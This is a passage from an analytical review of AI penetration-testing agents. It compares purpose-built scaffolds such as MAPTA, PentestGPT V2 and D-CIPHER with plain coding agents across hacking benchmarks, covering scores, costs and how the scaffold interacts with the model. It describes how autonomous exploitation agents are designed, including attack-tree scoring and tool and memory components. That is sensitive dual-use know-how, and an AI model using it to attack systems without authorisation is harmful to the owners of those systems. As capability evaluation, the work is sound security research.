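Microsoft's June result is more informative because the company kept the same models while it rebuilt the pipeline. The rise from 88.45% to 96.5% is evidence that engineering still mattered with 2026 models. But Microsoft did not state the scoring rule behind the May figure in its June post, so a change of rule may explain part of the rise. To measure how much the scaffold helps, Microsoft would also need to run a generic agent with MDASH's models.

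The company then ran MDASH with newer models on the 52 tasks that the rebuilt system had failed, and it solved 19 to 23 of them, depending on the combination of models. One improvement was that the newer models described suspected flaws more precisely. In one case, the older models had found the flaw but described it so vaguely that MDASH's checking stage rejected it. GPT-5.5 then identified the exact path that made the flaw real. The checking stage, which keeps false alarms down, caused ten of the 52 failures by rejecting genuine flaws.

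Microsoft concludes that systems and models "improve in complementary ways", but its experiment shows only that better models help MDASH. A generic agent might have gained even more from them. Microsoft also chose the 52 tasks because earlier runs had failed on them, so the old models would probably have solved some on a second try too.

TrendAI claims a lead of more than 12 points over GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that TrendAI scored about 97%. About 30% of its successful proofs involved no call to a language model, so ordinary software evidently produced them. That part of a specialised system's score does not depend on the underlying model, although a generic agent could get similar results if its model ran similar software.

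With scores this high, Level 1 has little room left to show improvement. depthfirst argues that some of the remaining failures come from mismatches in the benchmark, and that a difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than ability. Developers are moving to other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's current flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, got a perfect score on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so that benchmark has no room left for higher scores either.

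Checking whether models saw the tasks in training has also become harder. In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared four models' success rates on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. They found no significant difference for any of the models, though the samples of later flaws were small. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the 142 newer ones. The newest flaw in the benchmark dates from April 2025, so this comparison can't be made for models trained on later data.

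### A private suite with the same problem

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, avoids most of this exposure by keeping its tasks private. In its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the success rate on the hardest "Atomic Tasks" stays near zero until mid-2025, then rises to about 60% by late autumn. Each rate is the average for the most capable public models at the time, on a fixed set of tasks.

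Irregular states that the points on that curve differ in their scaffolds as well as their models, and it attributes the rise to better reasoning, better training data, and changes in scaffolding and tools. The curve would look the same whether the new models would have scored 5% or 55% in the old scaffold. Running the late-2025 models in the early-2025 scaffold, and the older models in the newer one, would show how much the models and the scaffolds each contributed.

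The most recent results extend the trend but don't settle that question. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 Atomic challenges at least once. This is a pass@k figure, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier average success rates. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of longer and more realistic scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with Astra.

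### How soon generic agents caught up

Score records are better for showing how long a specialised agent's published score went unmatched. EnIGMA's score was matched in under three months, but a new generation of models was not the main reason. Palisade used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, before the EnIGMA paper appeared. When GPT-4o also did the planning in place of o1-preview, Palisade's agent still solved 79 of 85 tasks. The model that caught up with EnIGMA already existed when the paper appeared, but lacked a competent general-purpose scaffold.

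On CyberGym, newer models probably played a larger part. depthfirst finished its evaluation before Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which came within about 3 points of depthfirst's score. Opus 4.6 passed that score in February 2026, reaching 67% with one attempt at each task. depthfirst's score therefore also lasted roughly three months, if Anthropic's agent counts as generic. MDASH's May score has lasted at least as long. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol was still about 4 points below it, although the benchmark had introduced its stricter scoring rule in the meantime.

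These intervals depend partly on when someone tests a generic agent. Palisade's techniques were well known, and another team might have used them to reach 72% before EnIGMA did. The three-month interval is therefore an upper limit on how long the specialised design was needed for that score.

The intervals also leave out any later improvement in the specialised system. Microsoft says that trying a new model in MDASH takes a single configuration change, so by the time a generic agent reaches MDASH's May score, the current version may be well ahead. A security team choosing between the two would need to compare them using the models available at the time.

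## Plain coding agents against purpose-built penetration testers on the same web tasks

The closest thing to a model-matched comparison for web hacking uses 104 tasks from XBOW, a company that develops an automated penetration tester. In published results on these tasks with GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, two specialised agents, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2, both scored higher than plain Codex did when Dhakal and colleagues ran it with the same models. Much of that lead may not come from the specialised scaffolds.

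### The XBOW benchmark

Waisman (2024) explains in *XBOW validation benchmarks* that XBOW hired outside penetration-testing firms to write the tasks. It gave them a list of weakness types to cover and let them design the tasks. Each task is a small web application in its own container with a hidden flag. The weaknesses range from faulty access checks to injection flaws, which let a visitor's input run as a command on the server or in its database.

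The firms wrote new applications, so no model could have memorised the solutions at the time. The tasks are now public, and newer models may have trained on them. XBOW put a marker string in the files and asked developers to keep them out of training data, but it can't enforce this. Dhakal and colleagues planted a new random flag before each run so that an agent couldn't reuse an old one, though it might still recognise an application.

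In August 2024, XBOW reported testing five professional penetration testers. The most senior solved 85% of the tasks in 40 hours, and the others solved 59% or less. Plain Codex with GPT-5, at 67.3%, would have ranked second among them. Five people are a small sample, and XBOW was promoting its own agent, which also scored 85%.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical attack on these web tasks at one to three steps, compared with five to ten on the simulated corporate network it also uses. If scaffolds help most on long attacks, this benchmark will understate their value.

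### What MAPTA adds to a model

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes three agent roles. A Coordinator plans the attack and either runs commands itself or hands a job to a Sandbox agent. Each Sandbox agent starts with a clean context to keep it focused, but all of them share one container and can reuse each other's files and logins. Once the Coordinator has a candidate attack, a Validation agent carries it out and returns a pass or fail with evidence.

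David and Gervais ran MAPTA's Coordinator on the XBOW tasks without the rest of the team. They gave it one tool for shell commands and another for Python, and used the flag to check whether it had succeeded. They judged a single agent sufficient because the applications were simple and came without source code. They used the full team on ten open-source applications, where it found 19 vulnerabilities.

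MAPTA scored 76.9% on XBOW as a single agent with a shell, Python and a prompt for security work. Dhakal and colleagues list several agent roles among the components that separate MAPTA from plain Codex, and they credit its lead partly to better planning. Those roles weren't running in the XBOW test, so they can't have contributed to the lead.

### What PentestGPT V2 adds to a model

PentestGPT V2 differs much more from a plain coding agent. Deng and colleagues built it after studying 200 failed runs by five older hacking agents. In 42% of the runs, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool or used one wrongly. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but lost track of its findings, stayed too long on one approach, or kept exploring without attacking.

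The first component deals with tool failures. It wraps 38 security tools in interfaces that specify their inputs and outputs, so the scaffold can reject a malformed request before running it. It also packages common sequences of tool calls and retrieves reference material when the agent encounters an unfamiliar service.

The second component decides where to spend effort. It stores possible attacks as branches of a tree and gives each branch a difficulty score:

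difficulty = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

*H* is the model's estimate of the steps remaining, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the open branches. *E* is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for a guess to 1 for a working login. *C* is the share of the context window in use, and *S* is the branch's success rate so far. The agent gathers more information if a branch scores above 0.6 and attacks if it scores below 0.3. Between those values, the model chooses. The scaffold drops a branch that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts.

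In an invented example, one branch has a confirmed weakness and the fewest steps left (*H* = 0, *E* = 0.8, *C* = 0.1, *S* = 0.5). Its difficulty is 0.18, so the agent attacks. Another branch rests on a guess that has failed several times (*H* = 1, *E* = 0.3, *C* = 0.4, *S* = 0.2). Its difficulty is 0.75, so the agent goes back to exploring. *H* is rescaled because the model is bad at counting steps. In a pilot study, its estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, but it ranked branches fairly well.

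On one practice machine, the original PentestGPT made 47 failed attempts to crack a password and never looked for another way in. Repeated failures raised V2's difficulty score, which made it look for alternatives, and it found one. The same rule made V2 fail on another machine, which used an undocumented network protocol. V2 dropped the necessary line of attack after three failures because the score doesn't separate hopeless approaches from unfamiliar ones.

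The third component, a memory, stores machines, services, logins and suspected weaknesses in a database outside the conversation and shows the model only what is relevant to the current branch. It starts compressing the context when the window is 40% full. Deng and colleagues chose that threshold after a test in which accuracy fell to 78% with the window 60% full. The test used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are much older than the models that V2 ran on, so the scaffold may be compressing context that a newer model could handle.

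### How three plain coding agents scored

Dhakal and colleagues gave Codex, OpenCode and Pi the same model, GPT-5, and a limit of $0.75 per task. Each agent worked in a sealed environment on a machine with standard security tools. The researchers ran every configuration twice on all 104 tasks.

| Configuration | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved twice | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
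| Codex, GPT-5 | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi, GPT-5 | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |
| Codex, GPT-5, detailed security prompt | 64 | 58 | 68 | 54 | $32.81 |
| Codex, GPT-5, security system prompt | 60 | 68 | 75 | 53 | $32.28 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 84 | 82 | 92 | 74 | $50.49 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 93 | $69.53 |

Codex's first-pass lead over OpenCode (*p* = 0.015) and Pi (*p* = 0.023) is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenCode and Pi stopped sooner on many tasks they failed, which made them cheaper but left fewer opportunities to recover from a bad start.

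The choice of generic agent affects the results more than the choice between Codex and MAPTA. MAPTA leads Codex by 9.6 points, OpenCode by about 24 and Pi by about 27. A researcher who used Pi as the baseline could have concluded that specialised scaffolds were indispensable.

The security prompts made Codex worse. It solved an average of 61 tasks per pass with the detailed prompt, nine fewer than with its default instructions, and 64 with the security system prompt. Both prompts also cost more to run than the default.

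With the default instructions, 22 tasks were solved in one of the two passes but not the other, which implies that chance alone moves the total for one pass by roughly three tasks (one standard deviation). Allowing for the variation in both conditions, the nine-task drop is about three times its standard error, so the detailed prompt probably did hurt performance. The six-task drop is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance.

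Dhakal and colleagues don't establish why the prompts hurt performance. OpenAI tuned Codex's default instructions for this agent and its models, and long security guidance may distract the model from them or push it to follow a checklist. A different security prompt might still help, but the results with these two show that adding security text can make a generic agent worse, and that a specialised scaffold's lead doesn't come simply from telling the model it is a penetration tester.

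### How much of the lead belongs to the scaffold

PentestGPT V2's published 85% is the best result from three trials. Deng and colleagues also report a mean of 83%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The best of three trials is usually about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or 2 points here, which explains the gap between the two figures. Codex's 79.8% is a mean over two passes, so it should be compared with the 83%.

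| Measure | MAPTA, GPT-5 | PentestGPT V2, GPT-5.2, best trial | PentestGPT V2, GPT-5.2, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent | 76.9% | 85% | 83% |
| Plain Codex, mean | 67.3% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Gain in points | 9.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Share of Codex's failures removed | 29% | 26% | 16% |
| Odds ratio | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The gain almost halves in points but hardly changes as a share of failures when V2's best trial is used. It falls clearly on all three measures when V2's mean is used instead. But the columns compare two different scaffolds, and either might have done better or worse with the other's model.

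The 3.2-point gap amounts to about three tasks and could be due to chance or to a difference in reasoning effort. PentestGPT V2 scored 85% with GPT-5.2's thinking mode on, but with it off scored 76%, below plain Codex. On this benchmark, then, PentestGPT V2's elaborate scaffold has no demonstrated advantage over a good generic agent with the same model.

MAPTA's lead of ten tasks is too large to be explained by luck between runs, but the two agents ran under different conditions. David and Gervais ran MAPTA with GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex with it at medium. Raising the same model from minimal to high effort nearly tripled its score on CyberGym. The step from medium to high is smaller, but even a small gain could matter here. MAPTA also received a description of each task, which occasionally hinted at the weakness. If Codex received only the web address,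 that gave MAPTA another advantage.

Both teams also had to repair the benchmark, because many containers relied on outdated software. David and Gervais fixed 43 containers and Dhakal and colleagues fixed about 40, so some applications may have differed between the studies. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They did not rerun either specialised system and call their comparisons with published results descriptive.

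MAPTA's lead is also uneven across types of weakness. It solved 11 of the 13 tasks on server-side template injection, in which a visitor's input ends up in the code that builds a web page, while Codex with GPT-5 averaged 6.5. On cross-site scripting, Codex averaged 16.5 tasks and MAPTA solved 13. MAPTA's scaffold may explain its lead on template injection, but newer models have since made up most of the difference. Plain Codex solved 81% of those tasks with GPT-5.2 and 92% with GPT-5.5.

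From these figures, I think the scaffold accounts for much less than the full 9.6 points, but measuring its share would require rerunning MAPTA at medium effort.

### Older agents and a weak baseline

Other specialised agents do worse than plain coding agents. Deng and colleagues ran five specialised agents from 2024 and 2025 on the XBOW tasks with GPT-5. Even in its best of three trials, each agent solved between 40% and 49% of the tasks. With the same model, Pi, the weakest of the three coding agents, averaged 50%, and Codex averaged 67.3%.

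One of the five, PentestAgent, is an older scaffold that gives separate agents different phases of the attack and retrieves security knowledge for them. Its best score rose from 49% with GPT-5 to 61% with GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, while plain Codex's average rose from 67.3% to 79.8%. PentestAgent gained about as much from the new model as Codex did, and stayed 18 or 19 points behind.

Deng and colleagues think such designs compensate for limits that models no longer have. In their view, summaries compensated for short context windows, and separate roles compensated for weak instruction-following. That would explain why the older scaffolds no longer help much, but not why they trail a plain agent by so much. The size of the gap suggests that they also hinder the model or that their basic components are worse.

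PentestGPT V2's large advantage over these agents is therefore a poor guide to its advantage over Codex. The same problem affects the experiment in which Deng and colleagues added PentestGPT V2's components one at a time, using GPT-5.2 in thinking mode. A bare shell with a simple prompt solved 54% of the tasks. Adding the tool interfaces raised that to 68%, then the tree search raised it to 77%, and finally the memory raised it to 85%.

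Plain Codex, with none of the security components, reached 79.8%, 26 points above the bare shell, so security engineering probably doesn't account for all of the experiment's 31-point gain. The starting agent kept only a sliding window of recent history and probably lacked many of Codex's general-purpose features. As in Palisade's work on InterCode-CTF, a competent general-purpose agent loop seems to provide most of the benefit a scaffold can add on short tasks.

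V2 may help more on longer tasks. With GPT-5.2, it compromised 12 of 13 practice machines, against 8 for the bare shell, and 4 of 5 machines on the simulated corporate network, against 2. On the network, the search and the memory each added one machine, and the tool interfaces added none. This evidence doesn't support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that their planning method has value "that model improvements cannot replicate", because they ran no strong coding agent on those targets and a difference of one machine in five is small.

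### What a better model did for plain Codex

Plain Codex gained 25 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, more than twice MAPTA's lead over it. Dhakal and colleagues also raised the spending limit from $0.75 per task to $1.50 for GPT-5.2 and $5 for GPT-5.5. The higher limit accounts for little of the improvement, since GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for $0.75 or less each, nine more than MAPTA had solved with GPT-5.

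The median run time also fell, from 165 seconds with GPT-5 to 54 seconds with GPT-5.5. Over two passes, GPT-5.5 used 103 million tokens, compared with 184 million for GPT-5 and 289 million for GPT-5.2.

The later scores could be inflated, since newer models are more likely to have been trained on public discussion of the tasks. Dhakal and colleagues suggest checking this with private targets or altered versions of the same applications. Either way, with only eight tasks unsolved per pass, this benchmark can no longer show much gain from a scaffold.

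### The price of matching a specialised agent by repetition

Plain Codex had two attempts at each task. It solved 81 tasks with GPT-5, one more than MAPTA, and 92 with GPT-5.2, about four more than PentestGPT V2's best trial. Dhakal and colleagues take this as evidence that repeated runs can close the gap in coverage. But MAPTA had only one attempt at each task, and would presumably have solved more with two.

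Two full passes of Codex also cost more, at about $55 compared with $21.38 for MAPTA's single pass. Rerunning only the tasks that failed would lower the Codex total to about $41, still nearly twice MAPTA's, based on Codex's average costs of $0.15 for a solved task and $0.51 for a failed one.

MAPTA was cheaper than Codex in a single pass too, at $0.27 per solved task against $0.40. Two other coding agents, OpenCode (about $0.21) and Pi ($0.23), cost even less, but they solved far fewer tasks and probably missed the hard, expensive ones.

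PentestGPT V2's cost is harder to compare with Codex's because Dhakal and colleagues compare a median with a mean. Deng and colleagues report a median of $0.18 per task for V2, while the Codex figure is a mean of $0.49. A few expensive failures can pull a mean far above the median. MAPTA's mean, for example, was $0.21 and its median $0.12. If V2's costs were equally skewed, its mean would be about $0.32, still cheaper than Codex but by a smaller margin.

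Failed tasks account for much of the spending. MAPTA's median cost was $0.07 for a solved task and $0.36 for a failed one. David and Gervais suggest stopping a run at about 40 tool calls, $0.30 or 300 seconds, since most successes come before then. A generic agent could follow the same rule, so some of a specialised scaffold's cost advantage may be easy to copy.

### Consistency when the peak score is equal

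Bouchari and colleagues test the effect of extra roles more cleanly, because they built all the designs themselves and ran them on the same 30 XBOW tasks. Their simple Executor solved 9 tasks with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5. A task counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded. When they kept GPT-5 and added roles, the total stayed at 19.

| Design with GPT-5 | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs, of 90 | Average steps | Average cost |
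|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 | 12 | 45 | 31.6 | $0.90 |
| Executor and Evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 | 28.8 | $0.64 |
| Planner, Executor and Evaluator | 19 | 16 | 53 | 24.1 | $0.59 |

The rise from 45 to 53 successful runs is about 2.5 times the standard error implied by the variation between runs, so it is probably real on these tasks. The smaller rise from 45 to 50 could be due to chance. Each successful run cost about $1.00 with the full design and $1.80 with the Executor.

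The saving came mostly from failed runs. All three designs needed about 11 steps when they succeeded. In failed runs, the Executor often kept trying loosely related ideas until it reached the 50-step limit, while the full design usually gave up at around 40. A stopping rule might achieve part of that saving without a Planner, but it wouldn't make runs succeed more often.

The Planner identified the weakness in 23 of the 30 tasks, and the other agents turned 19 of those diagnoses into working attacks. Bouchari and colleagues conclude that recognising the weakness is the main bottleneck. This fits the model's large effect on the score, since the Planner relies on the same model as the Executor and is limited by the knowledge in that model.

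Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 reached the same total in single runs. It averaged 45.5 steps and $1.26, more than any of the GPT-5 designs. It mostly failed on the same types of task as the full design, including blind SQL injection, where the agent must infer the database's contents from indirect signs, and race conditions, which depend on precise timing.

Bouchari and colleagues read the shared failures as a sign of fundamental limits in how language models reason about security, but later results count against that. Plain Codex with GPT-5.5 left only five of the 104 tasks unsolved over two passes, so it must have solved at least six of the 11 tasks their full design failed to solve, unless repairs to the containers changed those tasks.

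Newer models have also made plain Codex more consistent. Of the tasks it solved at least once in two passes, it solved 73% both times with GPT-5, 80% with GPT-5.2 and 94% with GPT-5.5. Extra roles may therefore lose their advantage in consistency as well, at least on tasks this short. However, Codex's cost per solved task rose from $0.40 to $0.72, because GPT-5.5's higher prices outweighed its lower token use.

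## Studies that cross several scaffolds with several models

On the XBOW tasks, MAPTA's lead over plain Codex comes from runs with GPT-5, and PentestGPT V2's from runs with GPT-5.2. Neither result shows how the lead would change with a better model. To find out, researchers need to run every scaffold with every model on the same tasks.

### How to read a grid

The smallest useful grid has two scaffolds and two models. Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *D-CIPHER*, ran a team of hacking agents called D-CIPHER and a simpler single agent on 200 university-level CTF tasks. Two of their models give this grid:

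| | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gain from the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 6.0% | 13.0% | 7.0 points |
| D-CIPHER | 6.5% | 19.0% | 12.5 points |
| Scaffold gain | 0.5 points | 6.0 points | **5.5 points** |

The interaction is the difference between the two scaffold gains, here 5.5 points. It is zero if the scaffold adds the same amount with either model, positive if it adds more with the stronger model (model and scaffold are complements), and negative if it adds less (they are substitutes). Here they are complements on all three measures of the gain, since the share of failures removed also rises from 0.5% to 7% and the odds ratio from 1.1 to 1.6.

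An interaction combines the random error of four success rates instead of the two in a single gain, so a study generally needs about twice as many tasks to measure it as precisely. Treating each rate as an independent sample of 200 tasks gives this interaction a standard error of about 4.4 points, so it could be due to chance. The true standard error is probably smaller because all four runs used the same tasks.

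### Early grids, in which agents failed most tasks

D-CIPHER has three roles. An Auto-prompter explores the task and writes the opening prompt. A Planner then assigns jobs one at a time, each to a new Executor that starts with an empty conversation and returns a summary. The single agent has a shell and reverse-engineering tools, but no separate roles for prompting, planning and execution.

Udeshi and colleagues also give scores for EnIGMA, the specialised agent with interactive tools, and for two more sets of CTF tasks. Subtracting the single agent's score from each specialised agent's gives these gains:

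| Scaffold gain, in points | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-CIPHER, NYU CTF Bench (200 tasks) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| D-CIPHER, Cybench (40 tasks) | not run | 0 | 7.5 |
| D-CIPHER, HackTheBox (50 tasks) | not run | 0 | 6.0 |
| EnIGMA, NYU CTF Bench | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| EnIGMA, Cybench | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| EnIGMA, HackTheBox | 8.4 | 0.3 | −12.0 |

D-CIPHER gained more with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with GPT-4o on all three benchmarks. EnIGMA's gains over the single agent follow no clear pattern, but they may be too low because EnIGMA probably used older versions of both models. Udeshi and colleagues copied its scores from its own paper, which first appeared in September 2024, but ran the single agent with versions of Claude and GPT-4o from October and November.

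Removing D-CIPHER's Planner lowered its score by 5 percentage points with Claude and 1.5 with GPT-4o. Removing the Auto-prompter lowered the score by 1 point with GPT-4o but raised it by 3 with Claude, to 22%, which Udeshi and colleagues report as their best result. A single scaffold may therefore contain one part that helps a better model more and another that hinders it, although these differences amount to two to ten tasks. When the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced Sonnet as Executor, the score fell from 19% to 13%, the same as the single agent's score with Sonnet.

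Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) found in *Cybench* that a scaffold's effect depended on the model. They tested two models with each of four scaffolds on 40 professional-level CTF tasks and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| What the scaffold provides | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Shell, with written reflection and planning before each command | 7 tasks | 7 tasks |
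| Shell, with commands only | 6 | 5 |
| Persistent terminal | 8 | 4 |
| Web search | 8 | 6 |

With the persistent terminal, Claude solved one more task than with the ordinary shell, and GPT-4o solved three fewer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra options help models that use them thoughtfully, while the added complexity can hinder others. A difference of a few tasks is weak evidence, but the pattern also appeared when the agents received intermediate questions to guide them, with the terminal raising Claude's total from 7 to 11 and lowering GPT-4o's from 9 to 8. None of the four scaffolds had attack planners or exploit modules, so the study compares variants of a fairly plain agent.

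In all these experiments, the agents failed more than half of the tasks. In the toy model of step reliability, the gain from a scaffold grows as a weak model improves, and shrinks only later. Scaffolds could therefore have helped better models more in 2024 and still have a shrinking advantage in 2026.

### How settings can distort a comparison

*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models in the D-CIPHER scaffold on 50 tasks. Success ranged from 8% with Llama 4 Maverick to 76% with Claude Sonnet 4, which shows how much the model matters within D-CIPHER. Because the study tested no other scaffold, it can't show whether D-CIPHER beats a plain agent.

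The study is more useful as a warning about how settings affect results. When Shao and colleagues raised the limit on the length of each reply from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, GPT-4.1 solved 10 tasks instead of 20. That drop is larger than most gains from scaffolds. Researchers who tune the settings for their own scaffold but leave the baseline on defaults may mistake the effect of tuning for the effect of design.

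However, some settings may appear best only by luck. Claude Sonnet 4 reached its peak of 38 tasks at the default value of each of the three settings the researchers varied. If they reused one default run in all three comparisons, a single lucky run could have produced all three peaks.

### Thirteen specialised frameworks against two plain agents

In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of specialised scaffolds so far. They collected 13 open-source penetration-testing frameworks from papers, code repositories and competitions, and ran them all with the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They added two generic coding agents as baselines, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, each with a short prompt and a terminal with security tools installed.

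Every system made two attempts at each of 22 XBOW tasks. A success earned two points on an easy task, three on a medium one and five on a hard one, for a maximum score of 130. The success counts below are calculated from those points.

| System | Points | Successes, of 44 | Successes on hard tasks, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 34 | 2 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 83 | 30 | 3 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 30 | 2 |
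| SickHackShark | 77 | 29 | 2 |
| Kimi CLI baseline | 72 | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Code baseline | 69 | 27 | 1 |
| Tinyctfer | 68 | 27 | 2 |
| The other eight frameworks | 18–55 | 9–23 | 0–1 |

The baselines ranked fifth and sixth of 15, ahead of nine specialised frameworks. If every success counts equally, Kimi CLI ties for fourth. With this model, the best framework, CTFSOLVER, had five more successes than Kimi CLI, while the weakest, an adapted version of the original PentestGPT, had 20 fewer.

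CTFSOLVER was the best of 13 systems on only 22 tasks, so luck probably contributed to its top score. It also runs several solvers in parallel, each following a different lead, and stops them all when one succeeds. Peng and colleagues describe this phase as close to running several independent single agents. They kept each framework's default limits, so they did not give the baselines an equivalent number of tries.

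Two of the frameworks use the same coding agents as the baselines, which makes the comparison cleaner. XBow-Competition (an open-source framework, not XBOW's own product) adds a library of security skills and a longer prompt to Kimi CLI, and it had one more success than the Kimi CLI baseline. Tinyctfer adds its own workflow to Claude Code and had as many successes as the Claude Code baseline. It makes the model test weaknesses through Python scripts instead of typing commands directly. On one cross-site scripting task, Tinyctfer recorded only that the site had blocked an attempt, while the baseline kept the site's full reply, which explained what the site would not accept.

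### Which components helped

Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge base, a store of attack guidance and examples, from six frameworks. They conclude that knowledge bases often do harm, but the evidence comes mostly from one framework, Cruiser. It went from 17 successes to 24 without its knowledge base, which had contained sample passwords that narrowed the agent's guesses at login pages. The other five frameworks each gained or lost at most two successes, which could easily be chance.

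The evidence better supports the conclusion that most of these knowledge bases had very little effect. LuaN1aoAgent searched its knowledge base in only half of its runs, and Cruiser in about a fifth. CTFSOLVER used stored knowledge most directly, running ready-made tests against every page it found. This reliably helped on a task that required knowledge of a particular published vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved that task fairly reliably, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the models' own knowledge. But the frameworks still had their knowledge bases in those runs, which may have helped the models.

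Having more tools also made little difference. CyberStrikeAI had 24 successes with 115 tools and 23 with 30. On one task, the 115-tool version never tried the tool made for that type of weakness.

Memory seems to have mattered more. H-Pentest began compressing its history at only 6,400 tokens, and CHYing kept only the ten most recent messages when it shortened its context. Both lost early findings, and CHYing repeated earlier attempts. LuaN1aoAgent, which stores findings and the links between them in a graph, had the most successes on hard tasks. Peng and colleagues based this explanation on their reading of the logs and did not test it by removing memory. Managing memory is also more a matter of general-purpose engineering than of security expertise, since mature coding agents already compress their history at sensible points.

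Results still seem to need checking with better models. Eight of the 13 frameworks reported a false flag on at least one task, and switching to Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate the problem.

### How the rankings changed with the model

Peng and colleagues then ran CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition with four more models. In successes out of 44, the results were:

| Underlying model | XBow-Competition | CTFSOLVER | CTFSOLVER's lead |
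|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 | 29 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 28 | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat version | 30 | 34 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 34 | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 38 | 1 |

CTFSOLVER's lead nearly disappeared with the two models that did best in these frameworks, and the order reversed with Gemini. The ceiling doesn't fully explain this, because the lead also shrank on the other two measures. CTFSOLVER had 29% fewer failures than XBow-Competition with the chat version of DeepSeek-V3.2, but 14% fewer with Opus 4.6.

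This looks like substitution, but the comparison is between two specialised frameworks. Peng and colleagues did not run the Kimi CLI and Claude Code baselines with the other models, so their study can't show whether the scaffold gain shrinks as models improve. Running those baselines with Opus 4.6 would have been the most informative addition.

Much of the interaction between scaffold and model came from ordinary control rules. XBow-Competition ends a run if the model replies without using a tool, and GPT-5.2 sometimes did this after about 20 of the 100 allowed rounds. With GPT-5.2, plain Codex solved about 80% of the full XBOW set, while XBow-Competition succeeded in half of its attempts on Peng and colleagues' selection. The tasks differ, but the stopping rule probably held the model back. In CTFSOLVER, Gemini sometimes reached the 30-round limit when it was close to a solution.

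A better model can also use a component that a weaker one ignores. XBow-Competition includes a sub-agent that DeepSeek never called, so a study that removed it while using DeepSeek would have shown no effect. Opus 4.6 called the sub-agent on a few of the harder tasks, and on one of them the sub-agent, working with a clean context, completed the attack.

### How far generic agents differ from one another

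Wiz, a cloud-security company, tests many more models in its *Cyber Model Arena*, which covers 257 security challenges and takes the best of three runs on each. All four of its agents are generic (Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Codex), so the results show how much the choice of baseline can matter, and whether it matters less with better models, but not what a specialised scaffold adds.

| Underlying model | Claude Code | OpenCode | Gemini CLI |
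|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.2% | 19.4% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.2% | 22.6% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.9% | 29.5% | 25.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.1% | 33.9% | 23.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 36.8% | 26.2% |

Claude Code leads OpenCode by 9.8 points with Haiku 4.5 and by 10.8 with Opus 4.6. Its lead over Gemini CLI grows from 16.9 points to 21.4. These overall scores give no evidence that stronger models make the scaffold matter less.

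The results differ by category. Most of Claude Code's lead over OpenCode comes from finding vulnerabilities in source code, where it is 29 to 35 points ahead with all five models. On the 31 web challenges, which require a working attack, it leads by three tasks with Haiku 4.5 and by one with each Sonnet model, trails by one with Opus 4.5, and ties with Opus 4.6. The choice of generic agent therefore stopped mattering on the web tasks as the Claude models improved. The task counts are small, though, and the pattern doesn't hold for Google's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 42% of the web challenges in either Gemini CLI or Claude Code but only 10% in OpenCode.

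Agents also tended to do best with their own developer's models. GPT-5.2 scored 24.3% in Codex and between 7.2% and 17.6% in the other agents. A fair test of a specialised scaffold would therefore compare it with the generic agent that suits each model best.

### Evidence from coding

Studies of coding agents have tested more combinations of scaffold and model than studies of hacking agents have. The coding studies mostly compare fuller agents with one that has little more than a shell, so they offer only indirect evidence about security scaffolds.

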